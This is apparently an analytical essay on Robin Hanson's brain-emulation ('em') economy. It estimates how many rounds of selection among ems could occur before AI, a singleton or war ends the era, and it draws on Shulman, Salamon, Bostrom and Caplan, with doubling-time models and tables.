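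Some ems would run much faster than this. Hanson describes a firm of 341 workers in which every boss has four subordinates. One em running 21 times faster than the rest could do the work of the top 21 managers, with no need for meetings among them. Two teams racing to finish the same software would both run at the highest speed available, and an em taking a day off could spend it at high speed and be back within two minutes. Hanson expects speeds to cluster into classes, since ems who work together need to run at similar rates. The fastest classes could live through many more subjective years than the typical worker. That would allow more rounds of selection, but only where their tests did not depend on slower colleagues or customers.

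### Copying minds and building computers

A saved mind is a file, so the time needed to copy it is its size divided by the connection's capacity. The roadmap's estimates of the storage needed for one mind range from 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10²⁸ bits. At the low end, a thousand links of one terabit per second each would move a mind in five seconds. At the high end, the same links would take more than 300,000 years, but a mind that needed so much detail would also take an impractical amount of computing to run.

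Any mind cheap enough to employ should be quick to copy. A simulation that updates the whole brain at every step has to read its whole state each time, so hardware that can run a mind can also read it out quickly. The connection to the second machine is the slow part. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, which is every 0.3 seconds for a kilo-em. Most of those copies would presumably record only what had changed since the previous one.

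Building a computer for the copy takes much longer than making the copy, since somebody has to make the chips, power supply and cooling. This affects the number of rounds because a successful lineage can spread either into new hardware or into hardware that less successful ems have given up.

If nobody ever gives up hardware, a lineage can grow only as fast as factories supply it with computers. If the favoured type then got all the new hardware, it would make up at least half the population after one doubling and 99.9 per cent after ten. But if every round had to wait for a doubling, the era would hold no more rounds than doublings, about seven to ten, however fast the ems thought.

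This limit would disappear if ems rented their hardware. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and its supporting services. An em who lost its job at such a wage could not pay the rent for long, and its machine could then be running a copy of a competitor within seconds. The length of a round would depend mainly on how long it takes to test a worker. Laws that guaranteed every em its hardware would greatly slow selection, even if they did not limit copying.

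### How fast factories can copy themselves

Hanson argues that output could double every month, every week or even faster once factories can make both machines and substitutes for workers. In his book, he settles on a doubling time of a few weeks, based partly on the record of past growth and partly on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods.

The second basis becomes a doubling time by simple arithmetic. Let T be the time a factory takes to make its own mass, and f the share of output that goes into new factories, computers and power plants. If each new factory starts work at once:

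**doubling time = 0.69 × T ÷ f**

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, and it appears because new factories help build more before the first doubling is complete. If T is four weeks, the economy doubles in 2.8 weeks when all output goes into expansion and in 5.5 weeks when half does.

Real factories do not start work at once. Builders have to put up the plant, install the equipment and get it running. If this delay is L, the growth rate g satisfies:

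**g = (f ÷ T) × e^(−gL)**

The table shows the resulting doubling times for a factory that makes its own mass in four weeks.

| Delay before a new factory works | All output reinvested | Half of output reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 3 months | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 6 months | 12 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 1 year | 19 weeks | 24 weeks |

A delay of one year makes growth four to seven times slower, even though the factories are just as productive once running. Hanson expects em builders to shorten such delays with modular buildings that go up quickly and don't last as long as ours. He also expects capital goods to become less durable, since a machine that lasts decades has little use in an economy that doubles every few weeks.

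Mass is also a poor measure of what an em economy has to reproduce. A metalworking shop may make its own weight in parts within weeks, but it cannot make a chip plant, and ems run on chips. Every essential product has its own supply chain, and in the long run the economy cannot grow faster than the slowest-growing chain it cannot replace.

Measuring by value gives a much longer doubling time. The buildings, machines and infrastructure of a rich country are worth very roughly three years of its output. At that ratio, an economy that reinvested everything would double in about 2.1 years, and one that reinvested half would take 4.2 years. Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, a doubling every 2.6 years, falls between the two. An em economy would probably double faster than this, because much of today's capital is houses and roads, which ems would hardly use, and many machines stand idle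 for lack of workers. Still, it would have to get about 40 times more output from each unit of capital to cut the doubling time from 2.1 years to 2.8 weeks. A doubling time of a few weeks looks like the fast end of the engineering range, and several months to a year or two seems at least as plausible early in the era.

### What slower factories change

If the era ends after a fixed amount of growth, slower factories make it last longer in objective time but don't change the number of doublings. Ten doublings multiply output 1,024-fold whether they take months or decades.

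| Doubling time | Ten doublings | Subjective years at a speed-up of 1,000 | Speed-up at which a century-long career spans one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 30 weeks | 580 | 1,700 |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 2,500 | 400 |
| 1 year | 10 years | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 years | 40 years | 40,000 | 25 |

Slower factories would give many more rounds of selection to lineages that could take over existing machines. At a speed-up of 1,000, those lineages would have about 70 times as many subjective years in the slowest case as in the fastest. Lineages that could spread only into new hardware would not gain any rounds, because their rounds happen only as fast as the economy doubles.

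That gain depends on ems still running at a speed-up of 1,000 when the economy grows more slowly, and one of Hanson's two reasons for that speed would then be weaker. With a doubling time of a year, a worker at a speed-up of 100 could finish a century-long career within one doubling and could meet colleagues up to 150 kilometres away. If employers always chose the speed in the last column, the era would last 1,000 subjective years in every row, and slower factories would add no time for selection. Employers would still have reasons to prefer faster workers, because customers want results soon and a fast em repays the cost of its training in less calendar time. Slower factories would therefore probably lengthen the era in subjective time, but by less than the third column shows.

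## Forecasts of what would end the era, and when

The speed of factories determines how long each doubling of the em economy takes, but the number of doublings depends on what ends the era. Writers have suggested three kinds of ending. AI not copied from a brain could become able to do ems' work for less than an em costs to run. A still faster kind of economy could take over, as industry took over from farming. Or one government or coalition could become strong enough to stop em lineages from competing. Hanson has worked out the AI case in the most detail, and he gives his estimate in doublings rather than dates.

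### Hanson's ladder

Some readers of Hanson's book accepted that ems might come first, but thought ordinary AI would follow a few hours later and leave no em era worth studying. Hanson first replies that today's economy grows mainly through innovation, so output doubles only when people have, on average, doubled their abilities across all sectors. AI research is one of many fields advancing together, and as long as its pace relative to the others stays the same, human-level AI is a fixed number of economic doublings away. Faster growth would bring it sooner but would not change that number.

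He estimates that, at past rates, AI would take two to four centuries to match people in a typical one of its subfields. He bases this on informal conversations with AI researchers, most of whom thought their own subfield had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. An economy that doubles every 15 years doubles 20 times in three centuries. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, and an economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months.

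Ems might change the pace of AI research relative to everything else, and they might change how much of growth comes from innovation. Hanson considers both, and his reasoning amounts to this formula:

**doublings left = rungs left × G ÷ R**

Here R is the factor by which ems speed up AI research relative to other fields, and G is the number of times output doubles for each rung of innovation. Ems could help AI researchers by letting them inspect a working brain and try variations. Hanson doubts this would help much, because it would be like learning programming by reading other people's tangled compiled code, which is very hard. He allows at most R = 2, which leaves five doublings. But an em economy can also grow by making more ems. If half its growth comes from that, G = 2 and ten rungs take 20 doublings. He also expects computer hardware, which has driven some of the past progress in AI,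 to improve more slowly than before. He thinks these effects roughly cancel.

The estimate depends as much on the starting figures as on the corrections. Two centuries of remaining research would be 13 doublings and four centuries would be 27, so ems arriving halfway through would leave seven to 13. The halfway point is only an illustration. Hanson has guessed that ems will arrive within about a century, and a full century's wait would leave 13 of the 20 doublings.

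G is a bigger problem for the ladder than Hanson suggests, because his em economy grows mainly by adding workers. If innovation supplies a tenth of its growth, ten rungs would take a hundred doublings, which would multiply output by about 10³⁰. The Earth would run out of room and energy long before that. The ladder leads to this absurd result because it leaves out the research that the extra ems could do.

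### What extra researchers are worth

By contrast, Hanson reports his critics as arguing that cheap ems would make it possible to run a million AI researchers, each a hundred times as good as the average one and a million times as fast. Only about a thousand researchers have worked on AI at any one time, so progress would be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of it would take a tenth of a second.

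His best reply is that a million of these researchers would cost as much as a trillion human-speed ems, because an em's cost rises in proportion to its speed. An em economy that started with as much labour as the roughly 3.6 billion people who have jobs today would need about eight doublings to reach a trillion workers. It would need about 15, which is most of an em era, before a trillion workers made up only one per cent of its workforce.

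He adds that fast ems would speed up every field that does not depend on slow physical processes, so AI research would gain little on other fields. The quality factor is also doubtful. Some researchers publish a hundred times as much as others, but nobody can tell in advance who will, and copies of a star researcher assigned to new problems would not all repeat her success.

He also argues that extra researchers bring diminishing returns. Most useful innovation comes from outside formal research, and where people have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress seems to grow more like the square root of their number. Four times as many researchers would make progress only twice as fast. If returns were proportional, he says, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, but they don't.

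Diminishing returns alone would not make the em era last, though. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that multiple three centuries of progress still take only about eight hours. The era lasts longer because the researchers are expensive.

A rough model, which is not Hanson's, combines cost and returns. Let M be the amount of AI research left when ems arrive, measured in years at today's pace. Suppose that ems begin with as much AI research labour as humans now supply, and that this labour doubles whenever the economy does. If the pace of research rises in proportion to labour raised to the power k, the number of doublings before AI catches up is:

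**doublings = (1 ÷ k) × log₂(1 + 0.69 × k × M ÷ T)**

T is the economic doubling time, in the same units as M. Returns are proportional when k = 1 and follow the square root when k = ½. The table uses a doubling time of one month.

| Research left, at today's pace | Doublings with proportional returns | Doublings with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 10 | 19 |
| 20 years | 7 | 13 |
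| 5 years | 5 | 9 |
| 1 year | 3 | 5 |

With 150 years of research left, the model gives almost the same range as Hanson's ladder, although it does not assume that AI keeps pace with other fields. The two differ when little research is left. With five years left, which is only a third of a doubling at today's growth rate, the era would last about ten days on the ladder but five to nine months in the model, because ems need time to become numerous enough to matter.

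Both ways of counting have weaknesses. The model assumes that ems devote the same share of their labour to AI as people do now. If they devoted a hundred times as much, the 150-year case would shrink to four doublings with proportional returns and 12 with square-root returns. The model also assumes that only labour limits the speed of research, but AI research uses a lot of computing power, and ems would need the same computers to run on. If the economy grew more slowly, the era would contain fewer doublings, because more research would be done during each one. If output doubled once a year, the 150-year case would take seven to 11 doublings, or seven to 11 years.

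*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. The pace is even faster in Hanson's scenario, where an em economy makes 150 years of progress in ten months. He disagrees with people who expect a very short em era about whether AI would pull ahead of everything else during that time.

### What others have said about the gap

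Few people have put a number on the time between ems and AI of another kind, though several have argued that it would be short. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, says that emulation "is not a stable state". She argues that if human researchers can design an AI with general abilities, emulated researchers can do it faster, so a world of ems will move on either to such an AI or to a lasting halt in research. Like Hanson, she compares the brain to spaghetti code, but she concludes that programmers could improve it as evolution did, by trying variations. They could vary an em's biology or education and copy whichever version worked best, without understanding why.

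Salamon's only calculation concerns a race. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. A group with the same lead in emulation could run its ems at 1,000 times human speed and have 4,000 subjective years to design AI carefully. That is several times as long as ems at that speed would have in Hanson's ten months. But little of the selection he describes would occur, because it depends on rivals, and the group would have none until the four years were up. The group would choose its staff for reliability and could restart them from saved copies whenever they changed.

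Bostrom also expects AI to follow emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, describes the change from emulations to AI as a "second transition" after the arrival of emulations. The leading group could use its ems to develop AI with little disturbance from others. But in a passage quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on the same book, Bostrom thinks it fairly likely that AI will come before emulation, even if work on emulation goes quickly. Neuroscientists will understand parts of the brain before they can copy a whole one, and engineers could use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without reproducing any particular brain.

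People who have discussed emulation as a route to safe AI have moved towards the same view. Salamon's abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the report of another workshop held two years later. That group's best guess was that nobody should try to speed up emulation, mainly because doing so would bring superintelligent machines sooner. It put the chance of a good outcome at about 14 per cent if AI built from scratch came first.

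The discussion also raised a weakness in the hope that ems would allow more time for AI safety. One participant observed that a group with a monopoly on emulation could spend thousands of subjective years on it. But if several groups had ems, those racing to build AI would get the same extra years as those trying to make it safe, and those years would also bring the end of the em era nearer.

By 2023 the main worry was that emulation would come too late. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), which reports on a meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, considers whether faster work on emulation could make AI safer. The first condition it lists is that the time left before AI is not "ultra-short". One speaker, Lisa Thiergart, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Another, Jacob Cannell, argued that emulation makes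 economic sense only if its total cost, including scanning, is no higher than that of AI. His condition suggests a useful definition of the end of the era. Ems lose a job once AI can do it acceptably for less than the cost of running an em, even if the AI is not better at it, and the era ends when they have lost most of their jobs.

### If AI comes first

Hanson's argument depends on AI being centuries away. He has said that even if ems take many centuries, they will still arrive before human-level AI of the usual kind. Other people's enthusiasm for new AI systems did not persuade him, because he remembered older demonstrations that had looked just as impressive in their time.

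On the ladder, AI should have covered about 3 per cent of the distance from its starting point to human level in the decade since his book came out, because ten years is two-thirds of a doubling if the world economy doubles every 15 years. That is very hard to reconcile with the state of AI in 2026, and progress in AI has plainly outpaced the growth of the world economy. Among the year's evidence, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an OpenAI report that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and a statement by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies calling for an international effort to manage the speed of development.

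Some forecasters now expect AI to take over a large part of skilled work within a few years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and his colleague Eli's moved by a similar amount. These are the judgements of a small group, and software is unusually easy to automate because a program can be tested as soon as it is written. Robert Wiblin, who reviewed the year's evidence for 80,000 Hours, found much of it less decisive than it first looks. AI systems still struggle with complicated real-world work. Some of the best tests of this use a real café and shop, where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

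Even on a cautious reading, ems are far behind. According to the report on the Oxfordshire meeting, Hanson said the age of ems could begin in the next century. At the other extreme, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, by 2028. He thought that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Nobody has yet scanned more than a tiny piece of human brain in that much detail.

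Specialists in preserving brains for future revival have an interest in emulation, but they do not expect quick progress in their own field either. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 of them, who thought emulation was the revival method most likely to be developed first. When asked when a regulator would first approve a preservation procedure for medical use, eight did not know, and the most common guess among the rest was between 2060 and 2100. These are not forecasts of emulation, and a research project could scan a brain without such approval, but the answers don't suggest that the field is close to success.

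If AI comes first, the em era does not start, because employers would have no reason to pay for scanning a brain and running an em when they could buy a cheaper worker. AI might speed up emulation, since machine learning already does much of the tracing of neurons, and Salamon mentions the possibility of using a partly controlled AI to develop emulation. But those ems would enter an economy where other machines did the work. There might be many of them, for example because people wanted to live on after death, but the number of copies of each would depend on money, law or affection instead of wages. The selection Hanson describes works through the labour market, so it would not happen.

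An em era could still happen, for example if AI stalled at messy work for decades, long enough for ems to arrive and take over that work. But much of the ladder would already be complete. If only one of its 20 doublings remained, ems would get a single doubling. Even the more generous model above gives them only seven to 12 doublings for 15 years of remaining research if output doubles every month.

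Governments could also ban work on AI but allow ems, which would give Salamon's "stable cessation of research". The era could then last as long as the ban did. To enforce a worldwide ban on AI among ems who think a thousand times faster than its human officials, an authority would need ems of its own. It would probably also be strong enough to control the copying of ems.

### A faster kind of economy

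Something other than AI might follow ems. In the blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson looks at the middle of earlier eras for signs of what came next. He finds that each era produced two innovations, one in calculating and one in communicating, which spread slowly and didn't change the growth rate but made the next era possible. Foragers developed reasoning and language. Farmers developed writing, about 5,000 years ago, and mathematics, with the first known textbooks about 4,000 years ago. Industrial societies developed computers and electronic communication.

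By analogy, ems might develop two such innovations partway through their era of a year or two. Hanson suggests a better language for expressing and manipulating brain states, which would let ems share thoughts directly and hand part of their thinking to other hardware. He also suggests something like combinatorial prediction markets, in which traders bet on combinations of events and the prices reflect the traders' combined information.

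He calls these crude speculations from three data points, and the dates are less certain than they look. He says the industrial era is 16 to 24 decades old, depending on how one counts, and the telegraph 18 decades old. On the shorter count, the telegraph is older than the era it is supposed to fall in the middle of. The industrial era also hasn't ended, so nobody knows where its middle is.

The idea still matters for values because a language for brain states could interfere with selection before the era ended. Selection multiplies whole minds, so an em's motives spread along with its useful skills. If ems could trade skills or thoughts separately, a lineage could acquire a skill without the motives. Competition would then favour pieces of minds, as in Bostrom's scenario of ems who outsource their thinking. The number of rounds of selection among whole minds would then be a weaker guide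 to where values were heading.

### One authority, or a war

Competition could also end while the em economy carried on, if a *singleton* formed. This is Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level that no rival can challenge. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that ems could form one more easily than people can.

His reason is that a saved mind has fixed loyalties. A government could test copies of one em in staged situations until it knew how that em would behave, then staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies. It would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before its views could drift. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related ems who accept this treatment for the sake of shared aims. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could also enforce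 a treaty by sending joint inspection teams everywhere and resetting the inspectors so that they carried no secrets home. Such a coalition could grow into a singleton by adding members.

Shulman expects ems to want a single power able to restrain competition, because otherwise competition would push every lineage into risky experiments on its own members' minds. He doesn't say how long such a power would take to emerge, but simple arithmetic suggests it could happen well within the era. If two blocs start at the same size, and one doubles its output every month while the other takes two months, the faster bloc is ten times as large after about seven months and a hundred times as large after about 13. A head start would matter even more. If one country were a year ahead of the rest in emulation, Hanson's ten doublings could all take place inside its borders.

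A singleton would not undo the selection that had already happened. Shulman warns that competition before it formed might have produced ems with quite inhuman values, so he recommends choosing the first ems carefully. Superorganisms would also weaken selection as they grew, because their members are copies that keep returning to the same saved state. Competition would continue between superorganisms, but there might be few of them, and each could defend its values against drift. Within a superorganism, managers could still test many versions of a worker and copy the best, so selection for skill could continue long after selection among rival lineages had stopped.

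War is a less orderly way for the era to end. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2016 post on Econlib, points out that an em lives through years in a single day, so even a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each em generation adds up to a very high risk in each human generation. He gives no figures, but the effect is easy to calculate. If each generation carries a risk p, the chance of conflict within n generations is:

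**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With generations of 30 subjective years and a speed-up of 1,000, a new generation begins every 11 days, or about 28 times in ten months. A 1 per cent risk per generation that the era ends becomes 24 per cent over ten months, and a 5 per cent risk becomes 76 per cent. Over 30 calendar years, the 1 per cent risk becomes a near certainty.

Caplan thinks the risk would grow as ems developed an identity of their own within a few generations. But the risk applies only if ems are psychologically like humans, and he expects people to choose the most robot-like candidates for scanning. Part of the risk depends on calendar time, because weapons take time to build and ems are unlikely to fight humans over a law that human politicians have not yet had time to pass.

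A war would not necessarily end the era either. Ems would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth but contribute nothing to production. If the ems won a war against the humans, they would take over the property and keep competing, perhaps under fewer laws. The era would end at once if the humans won by shutting down the computers. Shulman thinks superorganisms would be more willing than other ems to start a war among themselves, since losing 90 per cent of their members would be little worse than the deletions they accept every day.

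### Era lengths, from none to twenty doublings

As of late 2026, the strongest case seems to be that there will be no era. The longer eras in the table require AI progress to stop or slow dramatically, or emulation to advance far faster than it has. The calendar lengths assume that output doubles every month, but Caplan denies that the world economy will ever double even in a year. On the ladder, slower growth would lengthen the era in proportion, while the row based on research effort would contain fewer doublings if each took longer. The conversion to subjective years assumes a speed-up of 1,000.

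| Doublings | Assumption | Calendar length | Subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI does most work for less than ems would cost, before ems arrive | None | 0 |
| 1 | Ems arrive when AI has a twentieth of Hanson's ladder left to climb | 1 month | 80 |
| 4 | 150 years of AI research remain, ems put in a hundred times today's share of effort, and returns are proportional | 4 months | 330 |
| 5 | Half the ladder remains, and ems double the relative pace of AI research | 5 months | 420 |
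| 7 | One bloc grows twice as fast as its rivals and ends competition once it is ten times their size | 7 months | 580 |
| 10 | Half the ladder remains, and AI keeps pace with other fields | 10 months | 830 |
| 20 | Half the ladder remains, and half of growth comes from making more ems | 20 months | 1,700 |

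## Working lives: how long one round takes and how many fit

The number of selection rounds that would fit into Hanson's one or two years depends on how employers train, copy, use and replace workers. These steps differ greatly in length, and only some let one kind of mind displace another.

### From training to retirement

Hanson expects employers to train one em and then copy it, so that each worker's share of the training cost becomes tiny. He adds that they would want productivity to vary a lot among trainees and very little among workers. A firm that trains a hundred copies, each in a different way, needs only one excellent result, because it can copy the best trainee and discard the rest. Once the copies are at work, it wants their output to be predictable.

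Em children would be rare, since a firm can usually copy an adult and retrain it. The first scans would destroy the brain, and Hanson expects firms to make them from people at the peak of their careers. Later scans would come from younger people, who learn better. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, firms would mostly copy ems at a subjective age of about 50, just as they reach their most productive years. The best age would vary by job. Scott Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex quotes the book's figures for novelists, who do their best writing between 38 and 50 if they work by experiment and between 29 and 40 if they start from a concept.

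Most ems at any moment would be spurs, which MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) describes as lasting only a few hours. A spur starts work at the beginning of a subjective day and ends or retires by the close of it. Many of its tasks would take about an hour, because people tire. Mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent per minute of rest, so people need breaks for about a tenth of the working day. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because the firm does not have to pay for their sleep and leisure. But the firm loses whatever the spur would have learned from the task.

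In his 2012 talk, Hanson gives the example of a plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The remaining copy has the rest of the day off, so he remembers a life of two-hour working days, although about 99 per cent of the hours he and his copies live through are work. Alexander takes the idea further, with a "trunk" em who is on holiday every day and whose copies do all the work. The workers would have the outlook of someone who is always on holiday.

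Copying people one at a time would separate friends and couples, so Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams of a hundred or a thousand. In large labour markets, team members would start together, mostly socialise with each other, and end or retire together. In specialised jobs, colleagues would coordinate less about when they started and stopped.

An em who carries on from day to day would have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. Hanson thinks that within a few subjective centuries a mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and in an interview, Future Thinkers' *FTP030*, he suggests that this may happen after only a century or two. He bases this on a general hypothesis, defended in Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?*, that systems such as brains, software, species and single cells become more fragile and harder to readapt as they adapt to a particular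 context. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire offers the open-source software that runs the internet as a counterexample. Nobody can settle whether human minds become this inflexible, because nobody has lived for two centuries.

Retirement would be cheap, because a retired kilo-em could slow down to ordinary human speed.

### Which cycles can change the workforce's values

This working life contains four cycles of very different lengths: a spur's task, the replacement of a template, the replacement of a cohort of career workers, and a doubling of the economy.

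A spur's task usually leaves the population's values unchanged. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes an em lineage as a tree in which the leaves are copies that are erased and the branches are copies that have descendants. Spurs are leaves, so even if a spur's values change during its task, the next morning's spurs come from the same template. A firm can still learn about templates by comparing the output of a thousand spurs of one em with that of a thousand spurs of another, but this becomes a selection round only if the firm then changes templates.

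There is an exception when a firm keeps an unusually good copy and makes it the new template. Shulman suggests saving an em's state regularly, finding the moment when it works best, and copying that state for each short task. He thinks this might raise output several times over. This method selects among the moods of one mind, so a worker saved during an hour of rare enthusiasm would be enthusiastic in every copy, although the person it came from seldom feels that way.

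Replacing a template is the quickest way to change the values of a whole workforce. The new template may be a different person, or the same person with different training. Spurs make the change fast, although a spur's task does not itself count as a round. If a firm's workers all end within a subjective day, which is 86 seconds for kilo-ems, the firm can start the next day with copies of someone else. Teams would slow this down, because replacing one member may mean replacing the whole team. A motive that makes one person slightly less productive could also survive for a long time in a team that does well for other reasons.

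Replacing a career cohort can also change values, depending on where the new workers come from. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that ageing ems would give way to copies of fresh scans. Humans would age only a year or two during the whole era, so every cohort would draw on the same generation of people. Any changes the old ems had built up during their careers would be lost when they retired. Selection would carry over from one cohort to the next only through employers' choice of people and training. Employers could instead copy a saved younger version of an em who had done well, which would also discard the changes of later life.

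The size of the change also depends on how one counts ems. Hanson points out that sampling them by the memory they take up, the processors they run on or the wealth they own would give different results. If career workers all retired to a slow speed after a century of work, and the workforce doubled every month, there would be about three retirees for every four workers, but the retirees would use less than 0.1 per cent of the computing time. Counting each em equally would therefore give a lot of weight to the values of earlier cohorts, even though the latest cohort was doing almost all the thinking.

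An economic doubling changes which jobs exist, and so which workers employers prefer, and it adds hardware on which favoured lineages can expand, but it involves no comparison between minds. It takes about as long as a career only because Hanson chose the typical speed-up partly to make the two match.

### Building each generation from the best

Shulman describes a cycle much faster than career turnover. A group that controls an em teaches thousands or millions of copies by different methods and tests the results. It uses the methods or the copies that did best to build the template for the next "generation", and deletes the rest to free their computers.

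No step in this cycle has to wait for a career to end. If the course and the test together take a subjective month, a group running kilo-ems could complete a generation in 44 minutes. Shulman gives no length for a generation. A month would be enough only for narrow skills or attitudes that appear quickly.

Training many copies to find the best one would add little to the total labour. Suppose a firm trains 1,000 copies for five subjective years each, then fills a million posts with copies of the best one, each of whom works for a century. The training takes 5,000 years of labour and the work takes 100 million, so the training adds 0.005 per cent. Larger experiments bring diminishing gains. If the trainees' results follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Some of that lead would be luck, but the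 firm could find out how much by testing new copies of the winner.

If each generation starts from the winner of the last, the template gets older every round, which limits how many rounds the firm can run. If a mind stays flexible for 200 to 300 subjective years and each round takes five, the firm can run only 40 to 60 rounds before it has to start again from a younger mind. Shorter rounds would allow more of them, but the total experience one mind can absorb would be the same. The firm could avoid the problem by returning to the same young copy each time and improving only the teaching. Improvements would then accumulate in the curriculum, and values would change only as far as a better curriculum can change them.

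Like Hanson in 1994, Shulman considers crude modifications of the emulated brain. Those that worked would escape the limit from ageing, because a firm could apply them again to a young copy. Hanson assumes that engineers will have found about a thousand useful tweaks by the time competition has pushed wages down. Alexander thinks Hanson underestimates what tweaks could do to motives. Employers might keep every worker on the equivalent of a precisely targeted stimulant, or control the reward centres of their workers' brains. Such a tweak could spread through most of the workforce in a single round, or without any selection if firms applied it to the ems they already had. The number of rounds therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how far motives could change.

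How much a round changes the population's values also depends on whether rivals can copy the improvement. Shulman notes that some methods would work only on the em the group experimented on, while others would work on unrelated ems. A method that works on any em can spread without the values of the lineage that discovered it, but one that works only on a single lineage gives that lineage a lasting lead, and its values spread with its skills.

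The winning lineage might also choose not to spread as far as it could. Shulman argues that if an improved em copied itself without restraint, it would drive its own wages down to subsistence and earn little from the improvement. A group with shared aims could instead limit its numbers and spend the profits on more experiments, though it would then displace fewer rivals in each round than its advantage allowed.

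### Resetting workers to a saved state

An em that works for a subjective century has time to change its mind about its employer, its colleagues or the point of its work. Shulman's other proposal, which he describes for soldiers and officials, would prevent this in any workforce by resetting ems between changes of template. With a reset every subjective day, a job that lasts a subjective century would use 36,500 copies. Replacing one copy with the next would not be a selection round, because they all start with the same mind and motives.

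Resets would preserve what the last round had achieved, but would also remove a source of variation. Without resets, ems would diverge as they had different experiences, and some of the differences might be useful to later employers. With resets, new variation would have to come from deliberate experiments or from scanning new people. The firm also decides at what age to save the template. Hanson expects ems to become more agreeable, conscientious and trusting as they age, and to lie less, so a workforce reset to age 60 would behave differently from one reset to age 30, even if both came from the same person.

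A worker that is always reset cannot learn from its job. To avoid this, Shulman proposes taking a new snapshot once an em has learned what a job requires, and then making short-lived copies from that snapshot.

Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that a single central em, with only brief copies, would lose a great deal of innovation. Copies that work on different tasks adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge their adaptations into one mind. The em that is best on average across all tasks may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also doubts that anyone can separate a mind's values from the rest of it and keep them fixed while the rest adapts. He adds that human minds already fit well into loyal teams, and that making them fit better would probably weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

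These are good reasons to expect many templates, but weak reasons to expect slow rounds. Hanson accepts that training will have a natural efficient scale, at which all the workers in some range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained em. Within that range, a firm could use both of Shulman's methods. Lawyers, plumbers and accountants would each have their own templates, whose values could drift apart even if the templates all came from the same person. Selection in separate trades would run in parallel, so a thousand trades with 200 rounds each would still give only 200 successive rounds.

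Hanson also thinks that ordinary contracts would achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values. Before being copied, an em could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its costs. Some selection would still favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson thinks it would be much weaker than the selection needed to produce devotion to a superorganism. A smaller change in values should take fewer rounds, if the same test can detect it.

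### How many rounds fit in one or two years

The table below shows how many cycles fit into eras of one and two objective years at a speed-up of 1,000. The era length and the speed-up come from Hanson, but the counts do not.

| Cycle | Subjective length | Where the length comes from | Number in one year | Number in two years | Can it change the workforce's values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spur's workday | 1 day | Hanson | 365,000 | 730,000 | Rarely |
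| Training a new template | 5 years | Illustrative assumption | 200 | 400 | Yes |
| Raising a mind to adulthood | 25 years | Illustrative assumption | 40 | 80 | Yes |
| Career cohort | 100 years | Hanson | 10 | 20 | Yes, if the new workers differ from the old |
| Economic doubling | 83 years (one objective month) | Hanson | 12 | 24 | Only by changing jobs and adding hardware |

The count for training is the most debatable. People now take about five years to learn a profession, but an em who already has one might need only a year to learn a related one, which would allow 1,000 rounds in an objective year. A firm that waited ten years to see how its trainees turned out would get only 100 rounds.

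Raising minds from childhood would matter for any trait that forms early and hardly changes afterwards. If employers wanted to breed for such a trait and waited to see a full career before choosing, each round would take 25 subjective years of childhood, five of training and 100 of work. Fewer than eight rounds would fit in a calendar year. Hanson expects few em children, so most lineages would probably never go through this cycle.

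Monthly doublings for two years would multiply output nearly 17 million times, so the two-year column is not just a longer version of the same era. If the era instead ended after ten doublings, however long they took, the last row would be ten in both columns. The other rows would still double in the two-year column if ems kept the same speed.

### Waiting that faster minds cannot shorten

All these counts assume that a firm can judge its workers as fast as they think. If it has to wait a week to see whether a repair holds or a crop grows, at most 52 successive rounds fit in a year, however fast the emulations run.

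The next table adds such waits to the time the ems need for their own work. It gives the number of rounds in one objective year at a speed-up of 1,000, rounded to whole numbers.

| Wait for results | 1 subjective day of work per round | 5 subjective years | 25 subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 365,000 | 200 | 40 |
| 1 day | 365 | 129 | 36 |
| 1 week | 52 | 41 | 23 |
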